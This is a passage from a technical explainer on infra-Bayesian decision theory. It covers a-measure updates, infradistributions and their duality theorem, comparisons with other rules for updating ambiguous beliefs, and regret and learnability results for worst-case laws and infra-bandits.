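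Multiplying each utility by the probability that the distribution gave to the observation does not correct this, and alone it makes matters worse. After scaling, action $x$ scores 0.4 under $A$ and 0 under $B$, and $y$ scores 0.1 and 0.01, so $y$ still wins, and the minimum now falls on $B$ for both actions. A distribution that gave the observation a very low probability gets tiny scores, so it nearly always supplies the worst case.

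The missing part is the expected utility, under each distribution, from the case where the observation does not occur. This is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for $A$ and $0.99\times0.5=0.495$ for $B$. Adding it gives $x$ a score of 0.65 under $A$ and 0.495 under $B$, and $y$ a score of 0.35 under $A$ and 0.505 under $B$. The agent chooses $x$ because its worst-case score is 0.495, compared with 0.35 for $y$. The two plans had the same worst-case scores before the observation. $B$ now has little influence on the choice because its score is nearly the same for both actions.

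An a-measure, short for affine measure, stores both pieces of information. It is a pair $(m,b)$, where $m=\lambda\mu$ is a probability distribution $\mu$ multiplied by a scale factor $\lambda\ge0$, and $b\ge0$ is a constant. The value it gives to a utility function $f$ is

$$m(f)+b=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b .$$

Before any observation, each distribution $\mu$ in a credal set is written as the a-measure $(\mu,0)$. As evidence comes in, this becomes $(m,b)$, where $m$ is the unnormalised weight of the branch the agent is on and $b$ is the total value the agent expected from branches it can no longer reach. The agent still judges an action by its lowest value over the set.

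In the coin example, the agent intended to say "tails" if the coin landed tails. That half of the plan was worth $0.5\times1=0.5$ in COPY and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS, and these are the two constants. The observed branch has weight 0.5 in both environments. After heads, the answers are therefore worth

$$\text{“heads”}:\ \min(0.5\times1+0.5,\ \ 0.5\times0+0.25)=0.25,$$

$$\text{“tails”}:\ \min(0.5\times0+0.5,\ \ 0.5\times1+0.25)=0.5 .$$

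"Tails" wins again, with the same figures as before the coin fell.

### The update formula

For the general rule, let $L$ equal 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the agent's utility function. The agent first fixes what it would have done on the other branches, so that $m$ assigns a weight to every history there. The raw update is then

$$(m,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(L\,m,\ \ b+m((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

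It cuts the measure down to the observed branch and moves the expected utility of everything else into the constant.

Dynamic consistency follows in one line. If the agent's next actions lead to utility $f$ on the observed branch, the updated a-measure gives them the value

$$m(Lf)+b+m((1-L)g)=m\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)+b .$$

The right-hand side is the value the original a-measure assigned to the complete plan, with $f$ on this branch and $g$ on the rest. Every a-measure in the set assigns the plan the same value before and after the observation, so the minimum does not change, and neither does the ranking of the available actions.

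A second step, renormalisation, restores the scale on which a certain utility of 0 is worth 0 and a certain utility of 1 is worth 1. After the raw update, let $\alpha$ be the lowest value over the set when utility is certain to be 0 on the observed branch, and $\beta$ the lowest value when it is certain to be 1. Renormalisation subtracts $\alpha$ from every constant, then divides both parts of each a-measure by $\beta-\alpha$. For the coin, $\alpha=\min(0.5,0.25)=0.25$ and $\beta=\min(1,0.75)=0.75$, so $\beta-\alpha=0.5$. COPY ends with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. "Tails" is still ahead, since it is now worth $\min(0.5,1)=0.5$ and "heads" is worth $\min(1.5,0)=0$.

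COPY keeps a constant that no rescaling can remove, so the updated set is no longer a credal set. It belongs to the larger class of infradistributions, and Kosoy notes that updating a credal set usually has this result.

Bayes' rule comes back when the set has a single member. Starting from $(\mu,0)$, the raw update gives $(L\mu,\ \mu((1-L)g))$. Here $\alpha$ is the constant itself and $\beta-\alpha$ is $\mu(L)$, the probability of the observation, so renormalisation leaves

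$$\left(\frac{L\,\mu}{\mu(L)},\ 0\right),$$

which is the ordinary conditional distribution. The unrealised branches cancel out. They also cancel for a larger set if all its members agree on the probability of the observation and on the expected utility elsewhere, and in that case separate conditioning is correct. COPY and REVERSE HEADS agree on the probability of heads but not on what the agent would earn after tails.

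Renormalisation fails if $\alpha=\beta$, which can happen in more cases than Bayes' rule failing on events of probability zero. Suppose one distribution in the set rules the observation out and gives an expected utility of 0.1, while another gives the observation probability 0.5 and an expected utility of 0.8 if it does not occur. The first distribution limits the guarantee to 0.1 whatever the agent does after the observation. If the observation occurs, it shows that this distribution was wrong, but the distribution still sets the minimum, so the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Other hypotheses in the prior can then settle the choice, as with the hypothesis of certain doom, but an agent with only this hypothesis would have no guidance.

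### Is it a mistake to count branches that did not happen?

Bayes' rule requires only a distribution and an observation. The infra-Bayesian rule also requires a utility function and a policy for situations that did not arise, and either can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent had foolishly committed to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The constants would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, "heads" would be worth $\min(0.5,0.25)=0.25$ and "tails" $\min(0,0.75)=0$, so the commitment about tails changes the agent's best choice to "heads".

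Payoffs on the other branch matter in the same way. If REVERSE HEADS paid 1 after tails instead of 0.5, both constants would be 0.5 under the original plan, and the two answers would tie at 0.5. So two agents with the same hypothesis and evidence but different goals can have different updated sets, whereas two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence always have the same posterior. This makes an updated set a poor way to report evidence to someone with different goals. An agent that changes its goals would have to go back to its earlier beliefs and recompute the constants.

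The reader who proposed the 0.1 payoff thought the plan was at fault. Once the coin shows heads, "heads" earns 1 or 0.1 and "tails" earns 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow a past self's plan. Kosoy replied that one could ask a Bayesian the same question, since priors are subjective and nothing forces anyone's present beliefs to follow from their past ones by Bayes' rule. She added that regret bounds are defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. Appel replied by asking whether the reader, if told of such a problem in advance, would pay for a way to bind their future self.

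The comparison with Bayesians is only partly fair, because a maximin agent sometimes has to choose between keeping to the plan and ignoring what can no longer happen, while a Bayesian never does. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, observe that dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayes' rule and that it holds automatically under expected utility.

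Still, if the agent wants the best guarantee for its whole policy, the constants are part of what it set out to maximise. Saying "tails" after heads is one half of a hedge. It earns nothing if the environment is COPY, and the agent accepts this because in COPY the other half would have earned 1 had the coin landed tails. An agent that drops the hedge once half of it has lost does not get the guarantee it planned for. So the extra inputs look like a correct account of planning under this decision rule, and anyone who finds the result absurd is objecting to worst-case guarantees over whole policies, not to the arithmetic of updating.

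The case for keeping to the original plan is weaker when an agent has good reason to trust its present reasoning over its past reasoning. Kosoy accepts this for agents that learn from the results of computations, whose beliefs about the outside world can change in ways the usual update rule does not describe. Another reader doubted that limited agents need full consistency, since they sometimes rebuild their concepts irreversibly. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement the theory already meets, though she expects practical algorithms to use simplified updates.

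### An earlier form of the rule, and its rivals

Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) summarises their method. To compare two acts after an event $E$, the agent picks a third act $h$ and considers two plans, each of which follows one of the two acts if $E$ happens and $h$ otherwise. It prefers the act whose plan it originally preferred. The infra-Bayesian update makes the same comparison, using the agent's own policy on the other branches as $h$.

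Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different $h$, the best possible prize, so that the agent treats learning $E$ as a disappointment. When a single non-additive probability can also describe the credal set, this amounts to maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave $E$ the highest probability and conditions them on $E$. The equivalence that Kosoy acknowledges therefore concerns the general 1993 rule. The version with the best prize ignores the agent's actual plan and can contradict it.

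Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of acts. The 2020 work added an explicit object that an agent can store and update repeatedly. Two raw updates in a row give the same result as one raw update on both observations. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, an appendix to the 2020 posts, extends the rule to hypotheses about environments and proves that the result is again a valid hypothesis unless renormalisation fails. Because the raw update is linear, it creates no new corners in the set, so the software agent of Aryal and colleagues needs to track only a finite list of a-measures. Kosoy saw the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty, has doubted that the theory needed a good update rule, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

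Hanany and Klibanoff use a version of Ellsberg's urn to distinguish the competing rules. The urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow, and the agent's credal set puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. In one game a yellow ball pays 0, and in the other it pays 1.

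If yellow pays 0, the best plan is to bet on black, which guarantees 1/3, while red guarantees 1/4. If yellow pays 1, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 2/3, while black guarantees 7/12. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the two games are identical from that point on. A rule that ignores what yellow would have paid must therefore give the same bet in both games, which contradicts the best plan in one of them.

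| Update rule | Bet if yellow pays 0 | Bet if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| original plan | black | red |
| condition every distribution | black | black |
| maximum likelihood | red | red |
| infra-Bayesian update | black | red |

Conditioning every distribution puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7, so a bet on black guarantees at least a 4/9 chance of winning, while a bet on red guarantees only 3/7. Maximum likelihood keeps only the distribution with the most red balls, under which red wins with probability 5/9. The infra-Bayesian update restores the original comparisons by adding a constant, which is 0 in the first game and the probability of yellow in the second.

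Pires nevertheless defends conditioning every distribution, arguing that a cautious agent should reject a distribution only if it is sure the distribution is false. The rule keeps beliefs separate from goals and plans, but is not dynamically consistent. Pires concedes that it can seem extreme, because it retains distributions that gave the observed event a very small probability. Hill (2022) offers a more general rule, based on the agent's confidence in its beliefs, that includes both this rule and maximum likelihood as special cases.

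Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules are dynamically consistent and use no constants. They condition only some of the distributions, and which ones depends on the available acts and the act the agent chose. If yellow pays 0, the agent may keep the distributions that, after conditioning, give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7. If yellow pays 1, the range is 4/9 to 1/2. If a third option is added that pays 19/36 on either black or red, the two permitted ranges no longer share any value, so no single updated set works for both games. The updated beliefs remain ordinary sets of distributions, but which distributions the agent keeps still depends on the original plan.

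Other models keep the agent consistent by changing the plan. The agent works backwards from its last decision and assumes the worst case at each point, as if Murphy could choose afresh after every observation. In the coin example, it would count on 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails, an average of 0.25. It would never regret its plan, but it would see no advantage in always saying "tails", the policy that guarantees 0.5.

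## Infradistributions and the duality theorem

Updating usually turns a credal set into a set of a-measures with different scale factors and constants, so the theory has to specify which sets of a-measures count as beliefs. Appel and Kosoy call these sets infradistributions. Their first definition, from 2020, covered utilities between 0 and 1, and a later, simpler one covers any bounded utility.

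### The conditions on the set

Let $X$ be the space of outcomes, for instance all infinite histories. An a-measure $(m,b)$, with $m=\lambda\mu$, gives a utility function $f$ the value $m(f)+b$. A set $H$ of a-measures gives it the smallest of these values:

$$h(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in H}\; m(f)+b .$$

Here $f$ can be any bounded continuous function on $X$. For histories, continuity means that events far enough in the future have little effect on $f$, as with discounted utility.

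A small example will serve throughout. An agent has two distributions in its credal set. Under the first, a certain observation is sure to occur and the state is 0. Under the second, the observation has probability one half and the state is then 1. If the observation does not occur, the agent earns 1. Once it does occur, the raw update leaves the a-measures $(\delta_0,\,0)$ and $(\tfrac12\delta_1,\,\tfrac12)$, where $\delta_x$ is the distribution that is certain of $x$. The agent's belief about the state is now

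$$h(f)=\min\big(f(0),\ \tfrac12 f(1)+\tfrac12\big).$$

An infradistribution is a nonempty set of a-measures that satisfies five conditions. Three of them, convexity, closure and upper completeness, only require the set to include a-measures that never change a value. Convexity adds mixtures and closure adds limit points, which are harmless for the same reason as in credal sets. Without closure, Murphy might have no lowest-value a-measure to pick. For example, the a-measures $(\delta_0,\tfrac1n)$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$ have values that approach $f(0)$ but never reach it. Upper completeness means that if $(m,b)$ is in $H$, so is $(m,b+c)$ for every $c>0$. The added a-measure is worth $c$ more for every $f$, so Murphy never picks it. Without these three conditions, many sets would represent the same belief.

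The fourth condition is that the measures $m$ lie in a compact set. If $X$ is finite, this just puts an upper limit on the scale factor $\lambda$. Without a limit, a tiny change in utility could have an unlimited effect. If $H$ contained $(n\delta_0,0)$ for every $n$, a utility of $-0.01$ in state 0 would have a value of minus infinity. On an infinite space, the condition also rules out some kinds of ignorance, such as complete ignorance about a natural number, because Murphy could put the number beyond any finite range. It allows complete ignorance about an infinite sequence of bits, because the space of such sequences is compact.

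The last condition is normalisation, which requires $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$, where 0 and 1 stand for constant utilities. For the a-measures, this means the smallest constant $b$ is 0 and the smallest sum $\lambda+b$ is 1. Without normalisation, the weights in a prior would not show how much each hypothesis counts. A hypothesis with $h(1)=3$, for example, would count three times as much as its weight suggests. The choice of 0 and 1 is natural when all utilities lie between them. For a wider range it is a convention, and Appel noted that one could instead require $h(-1)=-1$.

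### Minimal points

A minimal point of $H$ is an a-measure whose constant cannot be lowered without leaving $H$. Every other member of $H$ has the same measure as some minimal point and a larger constant, so the minimum that defines $h(f)$ is always reached at a minimal point. Two sets with the same minimal points therefore give every $f$ the same value. They represent the same belief, and upper completion turns them into the same set. Conversely, two infradistributions with different minimal points give some $f$ different values. Appel thought these facts were elementary and that someone had probably already proved them in convex analysis.

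In the example, the minimal points are the two original a-measures and their mixtures,

$$\big((1-t)\,\delta_0+\tfrac t2\,\delta_1,\ \ \tfrac t2\big),\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The lowest value on this segment is always at one of its ends, so a program needs to store only the ends, as Aryal and colleagues' agent does.

Whether two sets represent the same belief also depends on which utilities are possible. Compare $(\tfrac12\delta_0,\tfrac12)$, worth $\tfrac12 f(0)+\tfrac12$, with $(\delta_0,0)$, worth $f(0)$. If utilities never exceed 1, the first is always worth at least as much as the second, so adding it to a set that contains the second changes nothing. If $f(0)$ can be 3, the first is then worth 2 and the second 3, so adding the first can lower the set's value. The 2020 definition allowed only utilities from 0 to 1, so its version of upper completeness had to add all such points. Getting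 from $(\delta_0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12\delta_0,\tfrac12)$ requires adding $(-\tfrac12\delta_0,\tfrac12)$, which has a negative measure. This is why the 2020 posts use signed measures, which the later definition does not need.

### The duality theorem

The duality theorem gives a second description of the same objects, with no mention of sets. The formula for $h(f)$ above matches infradistributions one to one with the functionals $h$ on bounded continuous functions that have these properties:

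1. $h$ is monotone: if $f\ge g$ everywhere, then $h(f)\ge h(g)$.
2. $h$ is concave: $h(pf+(1-p)g)\ge p\,h(f)+(1-p)\,h(g)$ for $p$ between 0 and 1.
3. $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$.
4. $h$ is Lipschitz: for some number $L$, changing $f$ by at most $d$ everywhere changes $h(f)$ by at most $Ld$.
5. $h$ has compact almost-support: for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a compact part of $X$ such that changing $f$ only outside it, by at most $d$, changes $h(f)$ by at most $\varepsilon d$.

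The last property holds automatically if $X$ is compact, and in particular if it is finite. To get from the functional back to the set, one collects every a-measure that never falls below $h$:

$$H=\{(m,b):\ m(f)+b\ge h(f)\ \text{ for all } f\}.$$

The example meets these conditions. Both terms increase with $f$, and the minimum of two linear expressions is concave. A sure 0 has value $\min(0,\tfrac12)=0$, and a sure 1 has value $\min(1,1)=1$. $L=1$ is large enough.

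The set can also be recovered by hand. Let an a-measure put weights $m_0$ and $m_1$ on the two states, with constant $b$. If $f(0)=s$ and $f(1)=2s-1$, both terms of the minimum equal $s$, so the a-measure must satisfy

$$(m_0+2m_1)\,s+b-m_1\ \ge\ s\qquad\text{for every real } s .$$

This forces $m_0+2m_1=1$ and $b\ge m_1$. The solutions with nonnegative weights are exactly the segment of minimal points, together with the same measures paired with larger constants.

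The proof uses Legendre–Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function by the planes that lie above its graph. Getting from a set to a functional is easy, because each a-measure gives a linear expression in $f$ with nonnegative weights, and a minimum of such expressions is monotone and concave. Properties 4 and 5 follow from the compactness of the set of measures, and property 3 is normalisation.

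In the other direction, the region under the graph of $h$ is convex, so at each $f$ there is a plane that touches the graph and never goes below it. This plane is the graph of $\varphi+b$, where $\varphi$ is linear and $b$ is a constant. If $\varphi(f)$ were negative for some $f\ge0$, then $\varphi(tf)+b$ would be below 0 for large enough $t$. But monotonicity gives $h(tf)\ge h(0)=0$, so the plane would fall below the graph. Hence $\varphi$ is never negative on nonnegative functions, and by Riesz's representation theorem it is integration against a measure $m$. (On a space that isn't compact, this step needs property 5.) Setting $f=0$ shows that $b\ge0$. Every such plane is therefore an a-measure, and the minimum over all of them is $h$.

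It remains to show that going from $H$ to $h$ and back adds no new a-measures. Because $H$ is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from any point $(m_0,b_0)$ outside it. Upper completeness determines which side of the hyperplane $H$ is on, which gives a function $f$ with $m_0(f)+b_0<h(f)$. So $(m_0,b_0)$ is not in the set recovered from $h$.

An ordinary probability distribution corresponds to a linear functional. Infradistributions generalize this only by requiring the functional to be concave instead of linear. For credal sets, the duality theorem is the known correspondence with lower previsions. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) states that, for finite spaces, a distribution belongs to a credal set exactly when its expectation of every $f$ is at least the lower expectation. Infradistributions extend this correspondence to include scale factors and constants.

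### The main classes

Several natural classes of infradistributions have both an equation for $h$ and a simple condition on the minimal points $(\lambda\mu,b)$. In the equations, $a$ is any nonnegative number and $c$ is any real number.

| Class | Equation | Minimal points have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | $h(af)=a\,h(f)$ | $b=0$ | $\min(3f(0),\,f(1))$ |
| cohomogeneous | $h(1+af)=1-a+a\,h(1+f)$ | $\lambda+b=1$ | $\min(f(0),\,\tfrac12f(1)+\tfrac12)$ |
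| C-additive | $h(f+c)=h(f)+c$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\min(f(0),\,f(1)+\tfrac12)$ |
| crisp | $h(af+c)=a\,h(f)+c$ | $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$ | $\min(f(0),\,f(1))$ |
| fully general | none | no further restriction | $\min(2f(0),\,\tfrac12f(1)+\tfrac12)$ |

Any two of the conditions $b=0$, $\lambda+b=1$ and $\lambda=1$ imply the third, so an infradistribution in two of the first three classes is crisp.

The running example is cohomogeneous but not crisp. The function $f=(1,0)$, which gives utility 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, has value $\min(1,\tfrac12)=0.5$. Halving the function gives $(\tfrac12,0)$, whose value is still $\min(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=0.5$, whereas a crisp belief would halve the value too. For constant utilities, the example differs from a crisp belief only above 1. It values a constant utility $c$ at exactly $c$ for any $c$ up to 1, but it values a constant utility of 3 at 2.

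Updating a credal set can produce each of these classes. The result is homogeneous if the agent would have earned 0 on every branch that did not happen, and cohomogeneous if it would have earned 1 on each of them. The coin example with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS gave a C-additive belief because both environments gave heads the same probability.

### What a non-crisp belief could mean

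A crisp belief guarantees an expected utility of at least $h(f)$, but only if the true distribution lies in the set. Scale factors and constants have no such obvious interpretation. The duality theorem makes this more pressing, because any monotone and concave way of valuing prospects, including ordinary risk aversion, corresponds to some set of a-measures. An early reader objected that the set seemed to be chosen to rationalise the agent's behaviour, when it should reflect facts about the situation.

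Kosoy's answer was that a non-crisp belief also makes a promise, but one whose strength depends on the true distribution. She compared it to a fuzzy property, which a thing can have to a greater or lesser degree. If the true distribution is $\mu$ and $H$ has a minimal point $(\lambda\mu,b)$, then $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\ge h(f)$. For the three special classes, this gives

$$\text{homogeneous: } \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\ge \frac{h(f)}{\lambda},\qquad \text{C-additive: } \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\ge h(f)-b,$$

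$$\text{cohomogeneous: } 1-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\le \frac{1-h(f)}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose a policy has the value $h(f)=0.9$ in the running example. If the state is certainly 0, then $\lambda=1$ and the policy earns at least 0.9. If the state is certainly 1, then $\lambda=\tfrac12$, so the shortfall from 1 can double and the policy earns at least 0.8. If the two states are equally likely, the minimal point with $t=\tfrac23$ has $\lambda=\tfrac23$, so the policy earns at least 0.85 on average. These values of $\lambda$ can be read as the degrees to which the three distributions belong to the belief.

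Non-crisp beliefs also lead to different behaviour. Let an agent with half a unit of money bet any part of it at even odds on one of two outcomes, and let its utility equal its final wealth. Kosoy points out that an agent with a crisp belief does best by staking everything or nothing. In the running example, a stake of $x$ on state 0 has the value

$$\min\big(\tfrac12+x,\ \tfrac34-\tfrac x2\big),$$

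which is largest at $x=\tfrac16$, where it is $\tfrac23$. So the agent prefers a partial bet, as a risk-averse person might.

Kosoy's reading explains what a non-crisp belief implies if it is accurate, but is less helpful about where the degrees should come from. The update rule supplies them after an observation, but when someone writes down a hypothesis from scratch, it is hard to see what evidence would favour a degree of one half over two thirds. Kosoy has said it is unclear how much generality the theory needs beyond crisp beliefs.

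### Building new beliefs from old ones

The functional description makes it easy to carry constructions over from probability theory, because one can usually replace each expectation in the ordinary formula with $h$.

| Construction | What it does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| mixture | combines hypotheses $h_i$ with prior weights $\zeta_i$ | $\sum_i\zeta_i\,h_i(f)$ |
| pushforward | turns a belief about $x$ into one about $g(x)$ | $h(f\circ g)$ |
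| infrakernel | assigns to each $x$ a belief $K(x)$ about $y$ that varies continuously with $x$ | $K(x)(f)$ |
| semidirect product | combines a belief about $x$ with an infrakernel into a belief about the pair $(x,y)$ | $h\big(x\mapsto K(x)(y\mapsto f(x,y))\big)$ |

Updating a mixture of hypotheses gives the same result as updating each one separately and then reweighting them. The new weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its old weight times $\beta-\alpha$, the number that renormalisation divides by. This number replaces the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. If nothing the agent does matters any more under a hypothesis, then $\beta=\alpha$ and its new weight is zero.

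The semidirect product describes a game in stages. Murphy picks a distribution for $x$ from the first belief, sees the result, and then picks a distribution for $y$ from $K(x)$. If every $K(x)$ is C-additive, repeating this forever gives a belief about infinite histories that agrees with the belief built from any finite number of stages. Without C-additivity, adding a later stage that doesn't affect a payoff can still change that payoff's value. For example, the infradistribution $\min(2f(0),1)$ assigns the value 1 to a guaranteed payoff of $1/2$, so an agent that adds such a stage to its model values that payoff twice as highly.

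When $K(x)$ is the same for every $x$, the result is the product of two beliefs, and unlike in probability theory, the order matters. Suppose coin $A$ is fair, the agent knows nothing about coin $B$, and a ticket pays 1 if the coins match. If $A$ comes first, Murphy sees how it lands and makes $B$ land the other way, so the ticket is worth 0. If $B$ comes first, Murphy has to choose how it lands before $A$ is tossed, so the ticket is worth 1/2.

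In programming language research, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) note in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* that the standard construction for convex sets of distributions also depends on order. Their language for imprecise probabilities removes this dependence by naming each source of uncertainty, so an imprecise coin has the same unknown probability of heads wherever it appears. If $B$ lands heads with the same unknown probability $p$ whether $A$ lands heads or tails, the chance of a match is $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ in either order. This approach fits an ordinary unknown coin better, while the semidirect product suits a world that may react to what has already happened.

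An ordinary joint distribution can always be split into a distribution of $x$ and a conditional distribution of $y$ given $x$, but a joint infradistribution can't always be split this way. One example is the belief about two flips of the coin whose heads probability is fixed at either 1/4 or 3/4. Each flip has a heads probability between 1/4 and 3/4, whatever the other one does. Recombining these two ranges with the semidirect product lets the bias change between flips, which lowers the value of a ticket that pays when they match. Appel and Kosoy prove that if a belief can be split into stages, it still can be after updating.

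### Semimeasures and domains

Work on AIXI leads independently to some of these objects. AIXI's prior includes every probabilistic program that might generate the agent's observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them out. The probabilities that such a program gives to the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, in which case they form a semimeasure. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

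On their reading, a semimeasure $\nu$ represents a credal set, the "core", which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability $\nu$ gives it. One of their examples gives each string of $n\ge1$ bits the weight $2^{-n-1}$. The two one-bit strings have weight 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing from the first bit on. The core consists of all distributions that are half fair coin flips and half anything at all, and the corresponding belief is

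$$h(f)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fair}}[f]+\tfrac12\min f ,$$

which is a crisp infradistribution. Wyeth and Hutter compute such values with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expectation to weights that need not add up, which in this case equals the minimum expectation over the core.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst-case value over the core provably equals the value function AIXI uses, because the worst continuation gives 0 reward forever, which is as bad as death. If 0 is not a possible reward, treating missing probability as death and treating it as ignorance give different values. Suppose action 1 gives reward 1, action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives reward 2, and the reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2/3 if the missing probability is death,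 but 4/3 if it is ignorance, because the worst continuation still gives reward 1 per step. So an agent that treats missing probability as ignorance can be bolder than one that treats it as death, even though it assumes the worst.

Wyeth and Hutter find that using the core has a computational advantage because, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value from below to any accuracy. This is not always possible if the missing probability is treated as the probability of death. They add that this does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, and that treating semimeasures as imprecise probabilities gives no reason to evaluate them pessimistically. Their work shows that credal sets arise naturally in a standard theory of ideal agents, but it does not independently support maximin.

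Infradistributions also connect to domain theory, which studies partial information and was first used to give meanings to computer programs. One infradistribution is more informative than another if it gives every $f$ at least as high a value, which means that its set is smaller. The union of two sets, after the usual completions, keeps only what both beliefs guarantee. Their intersection combines the information in both, and may be empty if the beliefs contradict each other. In *Infra-Domain proofs 1*, Appel (writing as Diffractor, 2021) proved some of the facts about limits that this approach requires. Appel hoped the approach would let programmers work with infradistributions in languages such as Haskell.

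In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) develop a related theory for credal sets. In their ordering, single distributions are the most informative. Polytopes, which are sets with finitely many corners, can approximate any convex credal set from outside, and a polytope's lower probability for an event is the smallest probability the event has at any corner. They prove that the map from credal sets to probability intervals is Scott-continuous, so as the polytopes converge to a credal set, the intervals computed from them converge to the correct one. They also give exact bounds for Bayes' rule with imprecise inputs. For example, if a hypothesis has a prior probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and the evidence has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and between 0.1 and 0.2 if it is false, the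 posterior lies between 0.31 and 0.69.

Edalat and colleagues condition a credal set on an event by conditioning each distribution separately. Their results show how to compute with crisp beliefs, but this way of updating has the dynamic inconsistency that a-measures were designed to remove.

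## Regret and learnability against a worst-case environment

An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which restrictions its world obeys, and a version of regret measures how well it does. Most of the learning theory uses only crisp beliefs, which have no scale factors or constants.

### Laws and what they guarantee

In the current formulation, which Gelb sets out in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, each hypothesis is a law. A law starts from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, any of which Murphy may use. When a policy $\pi$ meets an environment $\mu$, the two together produce a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over infinite histories. The law $\Lambda$ maps each policy to the closed convex hull of these distributions:

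$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal{E}\}.$$

Each classical notion then has a counterpart in which a minimum over $\Lambda(\pi)$ replaces a single expectation.

| | Classical | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis | environment $\mu$ | law $\Lambda$ |
| value of a policy | $\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma]$ | $V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U_\gamma]$ |
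| regret | $\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma]$ | $\max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-V_\Lambda(\pi)$ |
| the class is learnable if some policies $\pi_\gamma$ satisfy | $\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu)\to0$ for every $\mu$ in it | $\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda)\to0$ for every $\Lambda$ in it |

A law with a single environment is just that environment, so the right-hand column includes the left-hand one as a special case. Traps are therefore still a problem. For example, the pair of environments that send the agent to Heaven or Hell on its first move is still not learnable.

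Suppose the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the set behind $\Lambda$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma]\ \ge\ V_\Lambda(\pi)\ =\ \max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda).$$

An agent with low regret therefore gets nearly as much reward as any policy can guarantee under the law, even if $\mu$ is not one of the agent's hypotheses. If $\mu$ satisfies several laws in the class, the inequality holds for each of them, so the agent's reward is close to the best of their guarantees or above it.

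But this regret compares the agent's reward with what the law guarantees, not with what the true environment would allow. Suppose a law requires each of two levers to give an average reward of at least 0.3, and the left lever actually gives 0.3 while the right one gives 0.9. An agent that always pulls the left lever has zero regret on this law.

### Why infra-bandits are learnable

The robust bandits of Kosoy and Pathak are infra-bandits, laws under which Murphy responds to each action $a$ by choosing any distribution from a credal set $h(a)$. For example, suppose observations $x$ and $y$ give reward 1 and observation $z$ gives reward 0. After action $a$, the only constraint is that $z$ has probability at most one half. After action $b$, the only constraint is that $x$ and $y$ have equal probability. Action $a$ guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 per step, but action $b$ guarantees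 nothing, because Murphy can set both probabilities to zero and always produce $z$.

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi, who studied the theory as Kosoy's student, proves that any class of infra-bandits is learnable. The proof uses the policy that learns ordinary bandits. This policy plays the action with the highest average reward so far and explores less and less often, but never stops exploring. For example, it could explore only at steps whose number is a perfect square.

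Let $v(a)$ be the lowest expected utility that $h(a)$ allows after action $a$, and let $v^*$ be the largest $v(a)$, reached by action $a^*$. Always playing $a^*$ guarantees exactly $v^*$, and no policy can guarantee more, since Murphy can respond to every action $a$ with the worst distribution that $h(a)$ allows. It remains to show that the learning policy gets close to $v^*$.

Every time the agent plays $a^*$, its expected utility is at least $v^*$, whatever happened before. Because exploration never stops, the agent plays $a^*$ infinitely often. By a version of the law of large numbers, the average utility from $a^*$ then stays above $v^*-\varepsilon$ from some point on, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The last time the agent chose any other action for its average utility so far, that average was at least as high as that of $a^*$, so it was also above $v^*-\varepsilon$. The agent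 has played that action since then only to explore. Over all actions, the total utility after $T$ steps is therefore at least $(v^*-\varepsilon)T$, minus a term that grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

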